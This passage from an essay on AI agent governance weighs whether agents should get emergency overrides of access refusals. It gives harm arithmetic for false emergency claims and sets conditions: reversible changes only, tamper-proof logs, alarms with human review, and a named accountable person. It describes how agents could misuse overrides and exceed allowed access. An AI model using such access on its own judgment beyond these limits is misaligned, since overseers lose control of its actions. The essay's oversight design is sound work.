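Agents are also refused access constantly, and very few refusals involve emergencies. Suppose an agent is refused 1,000 times a month, once in a real emergency, and mistakes 1% of the other refusals for emergencies. It would use the override wrongly about ten times a month and rightly once. If each wrong use does 2 units of harm and the right one prevents 40, the override does about 20 units of harm to prevent 40 and is worth having. If each wrong use exposes confidential records and does 100 units of harm, the override does about 1,000 units of harm to prevent the same 40. The 1% is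 a guess, and an organisation should measure the actual rate with staged refusals before giving an agent a real override.

### Conditions for an agent's override

An agent should have an emergency override only if the organisation can meet four conditions.

The override should cover only changes that the organisation has practised undoing. That rules out sending messages, deleting data without a backup and reading confidential records. Tomašev and colleagues likewise argue that irreversible tasks need stricter limits on authority. The issuer should enforce this limit, because an agent under time pressure may misjudge what can be undone.

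An agent's override should be recorded in a log the agent cannot alter. If the log is down, the issuer should refuse an agent's override, but not a doctor's. If someone could die because the agent is refused, the hospital should have a person on duty to decide.

Using the override should set off an alarm that keeps calling people until somebody answers, and the agent should get no second override until that person has reviewed the first. Otherwise, an agent that misreads one refusal can repeat the mistake 50 times before anyone reviews it. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an organisation has to establish how many agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue or error. If 200 agents can set off the alarm and only one administrator is on duty, the organisation should give fewer agents an override.

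Break-the-glass access works for nurses in large part because the nurse who uses it is personally accountable. An agent can't be held accountable, so a named person has to accept responsibility in advance for giving it the override, and must have the authority to revoke it. That person will probably want to know exactly which files the agent can restore. If nobody is willing to accept that responsibility, the agent should keep calling the administrator and wait.
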